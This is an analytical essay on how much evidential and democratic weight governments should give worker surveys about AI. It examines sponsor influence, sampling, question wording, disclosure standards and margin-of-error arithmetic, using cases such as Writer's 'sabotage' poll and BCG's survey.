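# How Much Weight Governments Should Give Worker Surveys About AI

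## What worker surveys about AI measure

Worker surveys about AI ask people in the labor force about their experiences with AI at work and what they want and expect from it. Some consist of a question or two in a regular economic survey, while others ask dozens of questions about tasks, training, monitoring and job loss. These surveys have multiplied since late 2022, when generative AI, software that writes text or code on request, began to spread through workplaces. Politicians, unions and employers quote them in disputes over workplace rules, training money and how many jobs AI will destroy.

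A percentage from one of these surveys may count workers who expressed a hope, described their own working day, recalled an event or guessed at the next ten years. Newspapers will print all of these in the same form. How useful the figure is to a government depends on which of these it measures and on who answered.

### Who runs the surveys

Statistical agencies run some of the largest worker surveys about AI. In March 2026 the US Census Bureau asked workers about AI in a recurring household survey, and 55% said they had used it on the job for at least one of 11 listed tasks (*About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*, 2026). Central banks also survey workers to learn how AI is affecting wages and hiring. For the Boston Fed's *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, economists questioned a national panel of about 1,300 household heads in December 2024 and again a year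 later.

Independent pollsters often work with a partner that pays part of the bill. For example, Gallup worked with two nonprofits, Jobs for the Future and the Families & Workers Fund, on a study that found that 28% of US employees use AI at least weekly (Chalfant 2026, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*). Consultancies survey the workforces of their potential clients. *Surveying Surveys* (Duchan Solis and Mishkin 2024) lists one that the consulting firm BCG ran in 2024 with 13,102 workers around the world.

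AI companies also commission surveys, though often of the general public. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024), a review of 44 papers that used public surveys on AI, lists Google's *Our Life with AI* among the surveys that makers of generative models draw on. Groups with a cause run surveys too, with unions on one side and business lobbies on the other. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation, an affiliate of the country's main business lobby, produced *Half of small business workers use AI* (2026) with the polling company Ipsos. The foundation presented the results as evidence that small business workers use AI to get more done, not to automate their own jobs away.

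### How results reach policy

European lawmakers can cite survey results directly as reasons for a law. The European Parliament's resolution *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) asks the European Commission to act and cites two long-running EU surveys in its opening clauses. It notes that a computer program monitors the performance of 26.5% of EU workers, that 77% of Europeans support involving workers in the design and adaptation of workplace technology, and that 66% believe robots and AI will eliminate more jobs than they create. The first figure is a report of current conditions, the second a preference and the third a prediction, but Parliament presented them as if they were the same kind of finding. The Commission has since prepared a Quality Jobs Act. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De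 Stefano (2026) wrote on November 30 that the responsible commissioner hoped it would be adopted in early December, with a chapter on algorithmic management (software that assigns, monitors or evaluates work).

American efforts have centered more on the statistical agencies. In a statement attached to the 2026 budget, Congress encouraged the Bureau of Labor Statistics to evaluate AI's effect on the economy, including displacement, which means losing a job because its work is automated or no longer needed. Nine senators quoted that passage in a March 2026 letter, published with *Bipartisan Senators Push for Better Federal Data on AI’s Impact* (2026) from Senator Mark Warner's office. They urged the agencies to add AI questions to federal labor surveys, including the Current Population Survey, which covers about 60,000 households a month and supplies the official unemployment rate. That rate,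 one of the most influential numbers in economic policy, is itself based on what people tell an interviewer. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, published draft questions in *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026), and three senators introduced a bill on measurement, *S. 4742* (2026). At a July hearing on a related bill, one witness urged senators to set standard definitions so that measurements of AI's impact can be compared, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026).

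Duchan Solis and Mishkin want governments to survey workers in occupations exposed to AI continuously and to let the results trigger policy responses, much as economic policymakers already use the University of Michigan's survey of consumer sentiment. If a government did that, a badly worded question could lead to government spending.

### Whom a percentage describes

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of receiving an invitation. The poll behind Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* used one, because Ipsos recruits the poll's panel by sampling home addresses. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys, usually for a reward. Nobody knows their chances of selection, so the usual margin of error has no sound basis, as Gallup explains in its guidance on such panels. Probability samples can also be biased. The US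 Administration for Children and Families (ACF, 2024) warns in a brief on sampling that low response rates can reintroduce the bias that random selection prevents.

The base of a percentage is the group it is a share of, such as all workers or only regular AI users. The Census story uses three bases. The 55% who used AI are a share of all workers. The 24% who used it every day in the last week are a share of those users. The 31% who said AI saved them one to two hours are a share of only those who had used it in the last week, who make up 70% of all users. So about 12% of all workers (55% × 70% × 31%) reported saving one to two hours. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* applied the "about one-third" who saved that much time to all AI users, and a loosely worded line in the bureau's own story makes this mistake easy.

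Adoption figures can be percentages of firms or of people, not just of different subgroups of people. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the San Francisco Fed, Allen (2026) compares three figures for late 2025: 18% of firms had adopted AI, 41% of individuals used generative AI for work, and 78% of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted AI. All three could be right, since a few very large firms employ a great many people, most of whom need not use the software themselves.

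### Four kinds of answer

**A wish** is what the respondent wants to happen. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) asked US workers which of their own tasks they would like AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step work, to take over. Later events cannot prove such an answer false, but it can fail to express what the person wants. The sign of this is that the answer changes when the interviewer rewords the question or mentions a drawback. A wish can also rest on a mistaken belief. Of the 28% of participants who voiced fears or other negative feelings about using AI in their daily work, 45% did not trust its accuracy or ability, which was the most common concern. Better software might change their minds, but it would not show that they had misreported what they wanted at the time. Workers are the best source on their wishes because only they know directly what they want. The Foundation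 for American Innovation's draft questions cover use, time saved, training and job prospects, but not what workers would like to happen.

**An experience** is how work feels to the person doing it. The Boston Fed's economists asked respondents to rate the statement "Since the introduction of AI, I feel more productive at work." Workers can misreport this feeling, particularly if they suspect that a manager will see the answer, and a different answer given in confidence would be evidence that they had. They can hardly be mistaken about the feeling itself, but they can easily be mistaken about their output. A timed task that showed a worker to be slower with AI would refute "I am more productive" but not "I feel more productive."

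Workers' answers about their own experience also reveal patterns that payroll records don't contain. Among workers with some exposure to AI, the Boston Fed's economists estimated a 21% likelihood of worry about job loss for those who were neutral on whether AI had made them more productive, compared with about 6% for those who strongly agreed or strongly disagreed. The economists suggest that the neutral workers are using the tools without getting much out of them, which may be why they feel vulnerable.

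**A report of a fact** describes something that happened and that another person could in principle check, such as whether you used AI last week or whether your employer told you about a new system. The best check is often behavioral data, meaning records or measurements of what people do, such as software logs, timed tasks and experiments. AI companies hold much of this data, and Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026), in *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs*, argue for a legal duty to open usage figures to researchers so that they can test what people report. Logs have faults too. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, compared a national worker survey with measures built from chat logs and found that the log-based measures tend to sort conversations into generic activities that could belong to many occupations.

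Workers are a good source on facts they could see and can remember, though others who were there may disagree with them. The European Parliament noted that fewer than half of people in work say their employer informed them about its use of digital technologies, while more than half of employers and managers say they did. A manager may count a line in a staff email as informing workers, even if few of them read it. The two groups may also come from different workplaces, so the gap alone does not show that anyone is wrong.

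Other questions sound factual but can't be answered from memory alone. Census interviewers asked people how many extra hours they would have needed without AI, which they can only estimate, and the FRED Blog of the St. Louis Fed describes similar figures as "inherently approximate." The Philadelphia Fed reported in April 2026 that 62.9% of the employed adults it surveyed agreed that AI "is affecting the job market overall," but only 27% agreed that it was affecting their own job and career opportunities. Most respondents can observe their own job but know the wider market largely from the news, so the larger number is weaker evidence about the labor market than the smaller one.

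Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) presents a poll of 1,250 employed adults, about 3% of whom had lost a job to AI between 2023 and 2026. The true share is probably higher, because the poll left out anyone who lost a job and had not found another.

**A prediction** is a statement about what will happen. Sixty percent of the Boston Fed's respondents expected AI-related layoffs or a smaller workforce in their industry. Researchers can later check whether they were right, but only with the right records. These are mostly administrative data, which are records kept to run a program or a business, such as payroll, tax and unemployment insurance files. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Beech, 2026) describes the gaps in the American data. Unemployment insurance claims appear weekly but cover only people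 who file. The wage records that employers send to the states let researchers follow a worker from one employer to the next, but they arrive four to six months late and in most states do not include the worker's occupation. These records may therefore not clearly show whether a forecast about paralegals, for example, came true.

Many survey predictions are too vague to be proven wrong. One of the Foundation for American Innovation's draft questions is "How do you think generative AI will affect your future job prospects?" It has no date and no definition of "worsen," so no record could show that an answer was wrong.

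Layoffs depend mostly on the employer's budget, customers' orders and what the next version of the software can do. Workers cannot see these things, so they are not the best source of predictions. Duchan Solis and Mishkin argue that AI's realized effects on work depend more on the decisions of people and organizations than on the models themselves. Finance chiefs know their own plans, and in a 2024 survey that Duchan Solis and Mishkin cite, 54% of them intended to automate tasks within a year. Workers have useful knowledge of which parts of a job the software handles badly, but they don't know whether management will cut the post anyway.

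Some questions mix reports of experience with forecasts. The Boston Fed's economists also asked people to rate the statement "I am worried that I will lose my job due to AI," and the share who chose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale rose from 5% to just over 10% in a year. That is a notable rise in anxiety, but it is little evidence of future job losses, because someone who puts the risk at one in twenty may still be very worried if they have a mortgage.

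### How far a result should change a belief

The evidential weight of a survey result is how much it should change one's belief about a fact or a forecast. Probability theory gives a rule for calculating this change using odds. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 75% is odds of 3 to 1.

Posterior odds = prior odds × (chance of seeing the result if the claim is true ÷ chance of seeing it if the claim is false)

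The prior odds are what the analyst believed before reading the survey, and the posterior odds are what the analyst should believe afterwards. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will reduce employment in the country's call centers over the next two years. A pollster asks call center agents whether they expect AI to cut jobs in their industry, and a majority say yes. The official estimates that a majority would say yes in 80% of cases if the cuts were coming, and in 70% of cases if they weren't, because agents have read the same alarming headlines as everyone else. Under the rule, the official multiplies the starting odds of 1 by 0.80 ÷ 0.70, which gives odds of about 1.14, or a probability of about 53%. The survey raises the official's estimate by only about three percentage points.

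Now suppose the pollster instead asks the agents whether their employer has stopped replacing people who leave since it brought in AI, and again a majority say yes. The official puts the chance of a majority yes at 80% if the industry is about to shrink and 30% if it is not. The odds become 1 × 0.80 ÷ 0.30, or about 2.67, a probability of about 73%. In this example, asking the agents about something they had seen gives better evidence about the future than asking them for a forecast.

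The result also depends on the official's initial estimate. An official who began at 20% would end at about 22% after the first survey and at 40% after the second. Several similar surveys help less than they seem to. Four surveys like the first, with independent errors, would move an official from 50% to about 63%. If all four reflect the same headlines or use the same wording, the last three add very little.

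Both chances are judgments that the official has to defend. People tend to skip the second, which is how often this result would have turned up even if the claim were false. It depends on who paid for the survey, who answered and what the pollster asked.

Democratic weight is how much workers' wishes should count in a decision because the decision affects them, whether or not their forecasts are right. A worker who is wrong about call center employment over the next two years has as strong a claim to a say over the software that times their calls as a worker who is right.

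## Check who paid for the survey

A sponsor can shape a survey's results without falsifying any answers. It usually has a say in what to ask about, whom to ask, how to word the questions, which answers to release and what to put in the headline. An analyst who knows what the sponsor sells or campaigns for can go through these decisions one at a time and consider how a sponsor with the opposite interest would have made them.

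### Where the sponsor's choices enter

The TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, commissioned a poll from Survation on the effects of AI at work. HRreview's *Majority fear AI will threaten jobs, TUC poll finds* reports that 50% of people agreed that workers and unions should have an equal say with business over AI. A company that sells AI software has little reason to pay for that question, so if only software companies ran surveys, it would probably go unasked.

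The polling firm Talker Research published the questionnaire for a survey of office workers under the project name *AI won't steal your stapler*. The opening questions screen out anyone who does not work in an office role or has not used AI tools on the job in the past two years. Later questions ask how enjoyable people find AI at work and how willingly they are embracing it. Because the survey excludes people who have avoided AI altogether, its answers will be more favorable to AI than those of office workers as a whole.

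**Wording.** The same Survation poll found that 51% of the British public were concerned about the impact of AI and new technologies on their job. The TUC released that figure with its own AI strategy. Acas, a public body that advises on workplace disputes, had YouGov ask employees in Britain for their biggest concerns about AI at work, and 26% named job losses. Both figures can be true, because someone who is mildly worried about their job but more worried about errors could be in the 51% and not the 26%. The two polls also covered different groups, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

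A sponsor who asks many questions can choose which results to publish, and this can make a published finding much weaker evidence. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that employees are resisting AI. A sponsor asks one question that would produce a striking result 80% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false. A striking result would raise the official's odds from 1:1 to 4:1 (0.80 ÷ 0.20), or a probability of 80%. Now suppose the sponsor asks ten such questions and publishes only the most striking answer. The chance of at least one striking result is almost 100% if the claim is true, but it is still about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰) if the claim is false. The odds rise only to about 1.12:1 (1.00 ÷ 0.89), so the official should move only from 50% to 53%.

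The press release could look the same in both cases. The example assumes that errors in the ten questions are independent, but real questions overlap, so the loss is usually smaller. If the sponsor publishes all ten answers, the official can avoid the problem by counting how many support each side.

Whoever writes the headline for a survey can report that 29% of workers admit to something or that 71% do not, though the finding is the same. They also choose what to call whatever the 29% did.

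### The 29% who "sabotage" AI

In April 2026 Writer, a San Francisco company that sells a platform for AI agents, published a survey that it had run with the research firm Workplace Intelligence (Writer, 2026). Its best-known result was that 29% of employees, and 44% of Gen Z, admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. Writer's release listed this result fifth of six, under a headline saying that 60% of companies planned to lay off employees who won't adopt AI. The next day Fortune put the sabotage in its own headline, which began *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* and went on to say that they were intentionally sabotaging the rollout (Angelo, 2026).

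Writer and Workplace Intelligence surveyed 1,200 executives and 1,200 employees in the United States and Europe between December 17, 2025 and January 25, 2026. They included only employees who already used generative AI at work, in organizations with at least 100 staff. The 29% is therefore a share of AI users in larger organizations, not of all employees. Writer lists "refusing to use AI" as an example of sabotage, but nobody in the sample can have refused it completely. The respondents were split equally among human resources, finance, customer support, legal, marketing and sales, which looks like a quota, since few companies employ as many lawyers as salespeople.

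The label covers different kinds of behavior. Writer's other examples are entering company information into public tools and using unapproved tools. ITPro's *How to prevent employees from sabotaging AI rollouts* adds opting out of AI training and ignoring company guidelines. An employee who pastes a contract into a public chatbot because the approved one is worse has broken a rule and perhaps leaked a secret, but is trying to use AI more, not to make it fail.

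Writer's *Generative AI adoption in the enterprise* (2025), the previous year's edition, breaks the figure down. Of 800 American employees, 31% were "sabotaging" their company's strategy. Twenty-seven percent had entered company information into a tool that their employer had not approved, and 20% were using tools that their employer did not permit. Only about one in ten said they refused AI tools or training, produced poor work on purpose or tampered with performance metrics. If all of these are shares of the same 800 people, as the layout implies, then most of the 31% had entered company information into an unapproved tool. But Writer's summary of key findings illustrated sabotage with refusal to use AI, one of the rarer behaviors. The same survey found that 35% of employees paid for AI tools that their employer didn't provide, which people resisting AI would be unlikely to do.

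The 2026 numbers do not fit together well either. In a companion article, *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026), Writer reported that 35% of employees had entered proprietary information into public AI tools. That is more than the 29% who supposedly committed any kind of sabotage, even though entering such information counted as sabotage. Perhaps the pollsters asked people directly whether they were sabotaging their company's strategy, and some who had pasted in data said no. The 29% would then be a real admission of hostility. Or perhaps the pollsters offered a list of behaviors and Writer added the word "sabotage" afterwards, in which case the figure mostly measures rule-breaking. The release does not include the question, which readers would need to interpret the figure.

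The figures in Angelo's article also undercut its headline. Thirty percent of the employees who admitted to sabotage gave fear for their job as a reason, which is about 9% of all employees surveyed (0.30 × 0.29). Almost as many cited security risks (28%) or a poorly executed company strategy (26%).

Two other sponsors, the National Cybersecurity Alliance and the security company CybSafe, treated much the same conduct as a security risk, ASIS International reported. In their poll of 6,500 people in seven countries, 43% said they shared sensitive workplace information with AI tools without their employer's knowledge. The two organizations also noted that 58% of AI users had received no training on such risks.

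Writer recommended the kind of product it sells. In the release, its chief customer officer said that companies "need enterprise AI platforms that support deeper structural change." In the companion article, Writer described what successful companies have in common, said its platform "was built around that requirement," and cited an average return of 333% for its customers. In Workplace Intelligence's *Case Study* of the project, Writer's vice president of communications praised the research firm for "driving lead velocity," meaning a faster supply of potential customers, and credited the two companies' last joint survey with more than 100 media hits and 1.2 billion impressions in four weeks.

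None of this makes the answers false. The survey is reasonable evidence that many office workers who use AI use it in ways their employers haven't approved, and the cybersecurity poll supports this, but the survey is weak evidence that employees want AI to fail. A government that took the headline literally might worry about worker hostility, when the more common problem seems to be that people prefer tools their employer hasn't bought.

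### Three sponsors, one panel

It is usually hard to separate a sponsor's influence from differences in sampling. Three recent American surveys make it easier, because Ipsos ran all of them on its probability-based KnowledgePanel. Google paid for one, the liberal campaign group Groundwork Collaborative for another, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, for the third.

| | Google and Ipsos | Groundwork Collaborative | Epoch AI |
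|---|---|---|---|
| Interview dates | December 2025 | June 2026 | July 2026 |
| Respondents | 4,464 employees, plus a separate sample of 1,511 hiring managers | 1,533 people with a job or wanting one | 1,106 employed adults |
| Main subjects | Use of AI, skills, training, career benefits | Use of AI, effect on jobs, who gains | How AI does ten work tasks |
| What the sponsor or Ipsos published | Selected results, with question text under the charts | Full answers to six AI questions; wording but no results for 31 other items | Questionnaire and data files |
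| Finding in the lead | 5% of employees are "AI fluent" | 51% say owners and executives will get most or all of the benefits | 20% say AI now does a task that a person used to do |

**Google** built its survey around skills and training. Google and Ipsos' *The Path to AI Fluency* (2026) sorts employees into the 60% who do not use AI at work, the 35% who "explore" it and the 5% who are "fluent." It recommends that employers provide tools, guidance and training.

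Ipsos asked all 4,464 employees whether the benefits of using AI at work outweigh the concerns. The published results show that 63% of AI users put the benefits first and 66% of non-users put the concerns first, but they give no figure for all employees. If the question had only two answers, as the chart suggests, then 35% of users put the concerns first, after removing the 2% who skipped it. Users made up 40% of employees, so the share for all employees is (0.40 × 35%) + (0.60 × 66%), or about 54%. A majority of American employees apparently thought that the concerns outweighed the benefits, but Google did not report this when it published the survey.

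Google and Ipsos instead concluded from the split that using AI makes its benefits clear to employees and eases their concerns. A single survey cannot show this, because people who already see benefits are more likely to start using AI.

The evidence for career benefits comes from a small group. Among fluent workers, 12% credited AI with a promotion, against 3% of explorers. That 12% is about 26 of the 215 fluent respondents, and Ipsos asked what they thought AI had done for them, not for a record of why they were promoted. *Practical AI skills for everyone*, Google's announcement of an AI training certificate, then cited the report. A version of the announcement on Reworked described fluent workers as 5% "of those users", but they are 5% of all employees, or about one user in eight. It also reported that fluent workers are 4.5 times more likely to have received higher wages, without mentioning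 that the workers themselves had attributed the higher wages to AI.

**Groundwork** asked about the distribution of gains. It announced the results under the title *New Groundwork Polling Shows Workers Not Sold on AI in the Workplace*, and its brief, *AI at Work* (2026), leads with the 51% in the table. The brief leaves out the overall result for one of the six questions, where more workers saw a positive effect on their own line of work than a negative one (36% to 28%). That result is easy to find, though, in the full tables of Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026).

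The 31 items without results are mostly about job searches, pay and the risk of layoffs. Ipsos published the wording but did not say where the AI questions came among them. The order could matter because people who have just estimated their own chance of being laid off may answer a question about AI more gloomily.

For *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), Epoch AI asked people whether they use AI for a task, how much of the task it does, whether it saves time and how heavily they edit the output. These questions cover what people do with AI, not their hopes or fears about it. The data files are public, so other researchers can rerun every figure.

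A research institute such as Epoch AI has less to gain from a particular answer than a company or a campaign does, but it also wants readers. Epoch AI picked ten tasks typical of knowledge work and gave its report a title about AI replacing people, although no single task accounted for more than about 7% of respondents.

These three differ more in their choice of topic than in anything the pollster did. None published a question about what rules workers want for AI.

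### A union federation's poll

Unions pay for some surveys about AI. On May 12, 2026, the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, published a poll of 1,588 people conducted by David Binder Research. The poll covered the federation's own set of principles, the Workers First Initiative on AI. More than nine in ten respondents supported most of the program's safeguards, including requirements for training and transparency, according to the St. Paul Union Advocate's *Poll shows workers trust unions to deliver AI guardrails* (2026). The federation's president, Liz Shuler, called the program "a mandate to deliver" in a statement that The Stand carried.

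Agreement at that level usually means that the question didn't mention any tradeoffs. Few people will oppose training or transparency in the abstract. A 90% majority for "transparency" doesn't help a legislator choose between a rule that delays new software by three months and one that delays it by a week. The analyst should check the methods memo that the AFL-CIO published with the poll to see whether respondents heard any argument against the safeguards or any mention of tradeoffs.

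The memo should also establish who the respondents were. The St. Paul Union Advocate's headline refers to workers, while People's World's *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI* refers to voters. These groups differ because many voters are retired and many workers cannot vote.

The result still has democratic weight despite the federation's interest. If workers want a person to review hiring and firing decisions, they want it no matter who paid for the survey. But the federation's interest affects how confident one can be that they would still want it after hearing the other side.

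### What experiments on sponsors have found

Survey researchers have tested whether the sponsor's name changes how people respond. In *The Presentation of a Web Survey*, Tourangeau, Groves and colleagues invited members of two opt-in panels to a second survey a few weeks after a first one, and varied the topic and sponsor in the description. The members didn't know the two surveys were connected, so the researchers could use the earlier answers to see what kind of person dropped out. They found little evidence that the description affected the response rate or the mix of people who took part, but they did find signs that it shifted some answers.

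Other results are similar. *Sponsor Prominence and Responses Patterns to an Online Survey*, by Boulianne, Klofstad and Basson, studied a campus transportation survey at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The invitation came from either the campus transportation department or the campus survey center. The sponsor's prominence had no significant effect on how many people responded, though it did affect how many gave up partway through. *The Impact of Partisan Sponsorship on Political Surveys*, by Tourangeau, Presser and Sun (2014), summed up recent research on how researchers frame a survey request and described the effects as "often quite modest."

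These studies differ from a poll of worried employees about AI. Commuting is not a frightening subject, and according to *Should We Worry About Sponsorship-Induced Bias in Online Political Science Surveys?* (2019), the sponsor shown in online surveys is most often an academic institution. A worker might react more strongly to the name of an AI company or a union.

In the experiments, the researchers changed the description of the survey but kept the questions the same. They measured how respondents react to a sponsor, which is only a small part of a sponsor's influence. They did not test the effects of the sponsor's choices of topic, sample, wording and headline. In many polls, respondents never learn who paid, because professional rules let pollsters withhold the name if it could bias the answers. An analyst should therefore spend little time on whether the sponsor's name swayed respondents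 and much more on the questionnaire.

### The case for sponsored surveys

Throwing out every survey with an interested sponsor would be a mistake, because few would remain. Interviews cost money, and most people willing to pay for them have a stake in the results. Google paid for more than three times as many respondents as the Boston Fed had on its panel, and for a separate sample of hiring managers. Groundwork included people who were out of work, whom the Google and Epoch AI surveys left out.

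Sponsors also publish results that do not suit them. In a survey of several countries that Ipsos (2026) conducted for Google, respondents split 50% to 50% on whether AI at work will create jobs and help workers or eliminate jobs and hurt them. As an AI company, Google would presumably have preferred a majority for the first answer. Such a result deserves more weight than a convenient one from the same source, because the sponsor had a motive to leave it out.

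But a result that is bad for AI is not always bad for the sponsor. Writer, an AI company, reported that 48% of executives considered their company's adoption of AI a massive disappointment. Writer sells help with adoption, so the finding could help its business. A useful test is whether a finding weakens the case for what the sponsor sells or proposes. Even if it does, readers cannot know how many other unwelcome findings sponsors left unpublished.

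### Disclosure rules as a checklist

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) is the main professional body for American pollsters. Its *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) sets out what researchers must disclose. The current version, from June 2026, lists 12 items for immediate disclosure. When Writer published its survey in April, the 2021 version, which AAPOR explains in its *Disclosure Standards*, was in force and had only the first 11 items.

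| Item | What researchers must disclose | Writer's April 2026 release |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Strategy | Survey, focus groups or another method | Yes |
| 2. Sponsor | Who paid and who did the research | Yes |
| 3. Questions | Exact wording, answer options and any text that could influence answers | No |
| 4. Population | Whom the survey covers and where | Partly: Writer's download page for the report lists different countries |
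| 5. Sample | Probability sample or not, its source, any quotas and payments | No |
| 6. Mode | Online, telephone or other, and the languages | No |
| 7. Dates | When the interviews took place | Yes |
| 8. Numbers and precision | Completed interviews, and the margin of error where one applies | Partly: totals only |
| 9. Statistical weighting | How researchers weighted the answers, or that they did not | No |
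| 10. Data quality | Checks for bots, repeat entries and careless answers | No |
| 11. Limitations | A general statement of possible error | No |
| 12. Use of AI | Any part AI played in collecting or processing data | No, but AAPOR added this item later |

Writer met three of the 11 items in force at the time, partly met two and missed six. The discrepancy over countries matters. The release lists Ireland and the Benelux countries, while the download page, *The invisible crisis in enterprise AI* (2026), lists Australia instead.

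Under the 2021 rules, a short release could refer readers to a longer document for the methods, so the analyst should check Writer's full report before concluding that Writer never disclosed them. Under the stricter 2026 version, researchers should make a reasonable effort to keep readers from having to search several sources. AAPOR holds that its code applies to all public opinion researchers, members or not, but the penalty is censure, which may not deter an AI company.

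A survey can pass the checklist without being neutral. Talker Research belongs to AAPOR's Transparency Initiative and published its whole questionnaire, including the rule that excludes office workers who don't use AI. The questionnaire's list of possible fears about AI puts "if it makes my job redundant" next to "if it gains sentience" and "starting an AI revolution/war." Because the questionnaire is public, readers can notice these choices and discount the results.

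AAPOR also expects pollsters to correct their sponsors' factual distortions. Writer's headline referred to "60% of companies," but the figure is the share of executives surveyed, and several of them may work for the same company. By that standard, Workplace Intelligence should have asked for a correction.

An analyst can request the missing details. Some, including participation rates and the number of people behind each subgroup figure, are due within 30 days of a request. For the Writer survey, the analyst could email Writer to ask for the exact question behind the 29%, the source of the sample and the number of Gen Z employees behind the 44%. If Writer does not reply, the analyst should leave the 29% out of the briefing because its meaning is unknown.

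## Check who answered

The sample sizes that sponsors like to mention, such as 11,749, are less reassuring than they sound, because a larger sample reduces only the error due to chance in whom the pollster picked. If the people who answer differ from the people who don't, surveying ten times as many will produce much the same mistake.

### What the margin of error measures

Two random samples of the same workforce contain different people, so they give slightly different results. The margin of error shows how far this luck of the draw is likely to push a percentage from its true value. At the usual 95% confidence level, pollsters calculate it as:

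Margin of error = 1.96 × √(design effect × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here n is the number of respondents and p is the percentage written as a fraction. Pollsters normally set p at 0.5, which gives the widest margin of error. The design effect corrects for statistical weighting, because counting some people's answers more heavily than others' makes the results less stable, as if the sample were smaller.

Groundwork Collaborative's poll had 1,533 respondents and a design effect of 1.16, according to Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026). Its margin of error was therefore 1.96 × √(1.16 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,533) = 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points. Weighting reduced the poll's precision only slightly, to that of an unweighted random sample of about 1,320 people (1,533 ÷ 1.16). The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 US adults about AI that summer, but its margin was 3.48 points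 because its design effect was 1.67.

The formula can also expose mistakes. Gallup surveyed 23,717 US employees in February 2026, with a margin of error of 0.9 points. Carrier Management, a trade magazine for insurers, reported the same margin but a sample of 3,717. Even with no design effect, a random sample of that size has a margin of 1.6 points, so the magazine's two numbers could not both be right.

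BCG's *AI at Work* (2026) had 11,749 respondents in 14 markets. With no design effect, the formula gives a margin of error of 0.9 points for BCG too. This margin measures chance variation in a random sample, so it is meaningful for Gallup, which recruits its panel at random. BCG's slides do not describe random sampling. Seven of the 14 markets supplied between 1,000 and 1,014 people each, and the sample divides almost evenly between non-managers, managers and leaders, which suggests that BCG filled quotas. If it did, the 0.9 points would not be a valid margin of error for its survey.

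BCG's slides don't give a margin of error, which is better than giving a misleading one. AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) allows researchers to publish a measure of precision for a non-probability sample only if they explain the statistical model behind it. Otherwise they must say that they aren't providing one.

### How 250,000 responses can mislead

Surveys can rarely be checked against a nearly complete count. Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination could be in 2021, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was collecting records of the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with the CDC's figures.

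In 2021, three surveys estimated the share of US adults who had received at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. The largest, which recruited people through Facebook, had about 250,000 responses a week. In April it was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than 10 people would have been, and by May its estimate was 17 points too high. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per wave was 14 points too high. The smallest, by Axios and Ipsos, had about 1,000 respondents from the same panel that Ipsos later used for Google, Groundwork and Epoch AI. It was 4.2 points off in mid-May, and the CDC's figure fell within its margin of error in 10 of 11 waves.

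Bradley and colleagues explained the errors with a formula:

Error = data defect correlation × √((N − n) ÷ n) × σ

N is the population size and n is the number of respondents. σ is the standard deviation of the answers, which is 0.5 when a yes-or-no question splits people evenly. The data defect correlation is the correlation between whether a person's answer ends up in the data and what that answer is. It is close to zero in a random sample.

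For the Facebook survey, N was about 255 million adults, so the square root in the formula is about 32, and multiplying by 0.5 gives 16. An error of 17 points therefore needs a correlation of only about 0.01. Without the CDC's count, nobody could have seen such a weak correlation in the data. If BCG's 11,749 respondents stand for 200 million workers, a correlation of 0.001 between answering the survey and using AI would shift the result by about 6.5 points, seven times the supposed margin of 0.9.

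Statistical weighting can correct for a trait only if the pollster includes it. The Facebook survey's weights left out education, and the weighted sample still underrepresented people without a college degree by nearly 20 points. The Census Bureau included education and drew its households at random, but it could contact only the 81% or so for which it had a phone number or email address. Its survey's 14-point error is a reason to check how a pollster reached people even when the sample was drawn at random.

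*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply by the Facebook survey's designers, argues that no single number can show whether a survey is suitable for every purpose, and that theirs could still be useful for tracking trends. A constant bias would cancel out when one month is compared with the next, but this bias grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so the survey also exaggerated the trend.

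### Whom BCG surveyed

BCG describes 34% of its respondents as "frontline employees," which it defines as white-collar employees with no managerial responsibilities. Most readers would think of nurses, cashiers and drivers. The other two-thirds are managers and leaders, so a warehouse worker or a home health aide would not fit any of the three groups. The company sizes BCG lists start at $100 million in annual revenue, which excludes small businesses.

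This mix affects the results because senior people use AI more. Among BCG's respondents, 74% of frontline employees, 88% of managers and 93% of leaders used AI daily or several times a week. Axios' *Here's who's leading AI adoption in the workplace* (2026) reports the same pattern in Gallup's data. BCG led its press release with the finding that 47% of respondents say they now spend more time directing AI than doing their own work. But two-thirds of the sample already had jobs that involve directing other people, and BCG did not break the 47% figure down by role.

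BCG also reports that 67% of regular AI users enjoy their work more since adopting AI. The share was 57% among frontline employees, 65% among managers and 77% among leaders. Frontline employees were only about 30% of the regular users in the sample. Averaging the three figures in the sample's own proportions gives 67%, so BCG does not seem to have adjusted the result to the makeup of any real workforce.

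An analyst can make a rough adjustment. Assume that 80% of workers are frontline employees, 15% are managers and 5% are leaders:

(0.80 × 57%) + (0.15 × 65%) + (0.05 × 77%) = 59%

These shares are assumptions, but the result does not depend much on them. Even if every worker were a frontline employee, the result would be 57%. Strictly, the shares should describe regular AI users, among whom managers are more common, but correcting for this with BCG's usage rates raises the result only to 60%.

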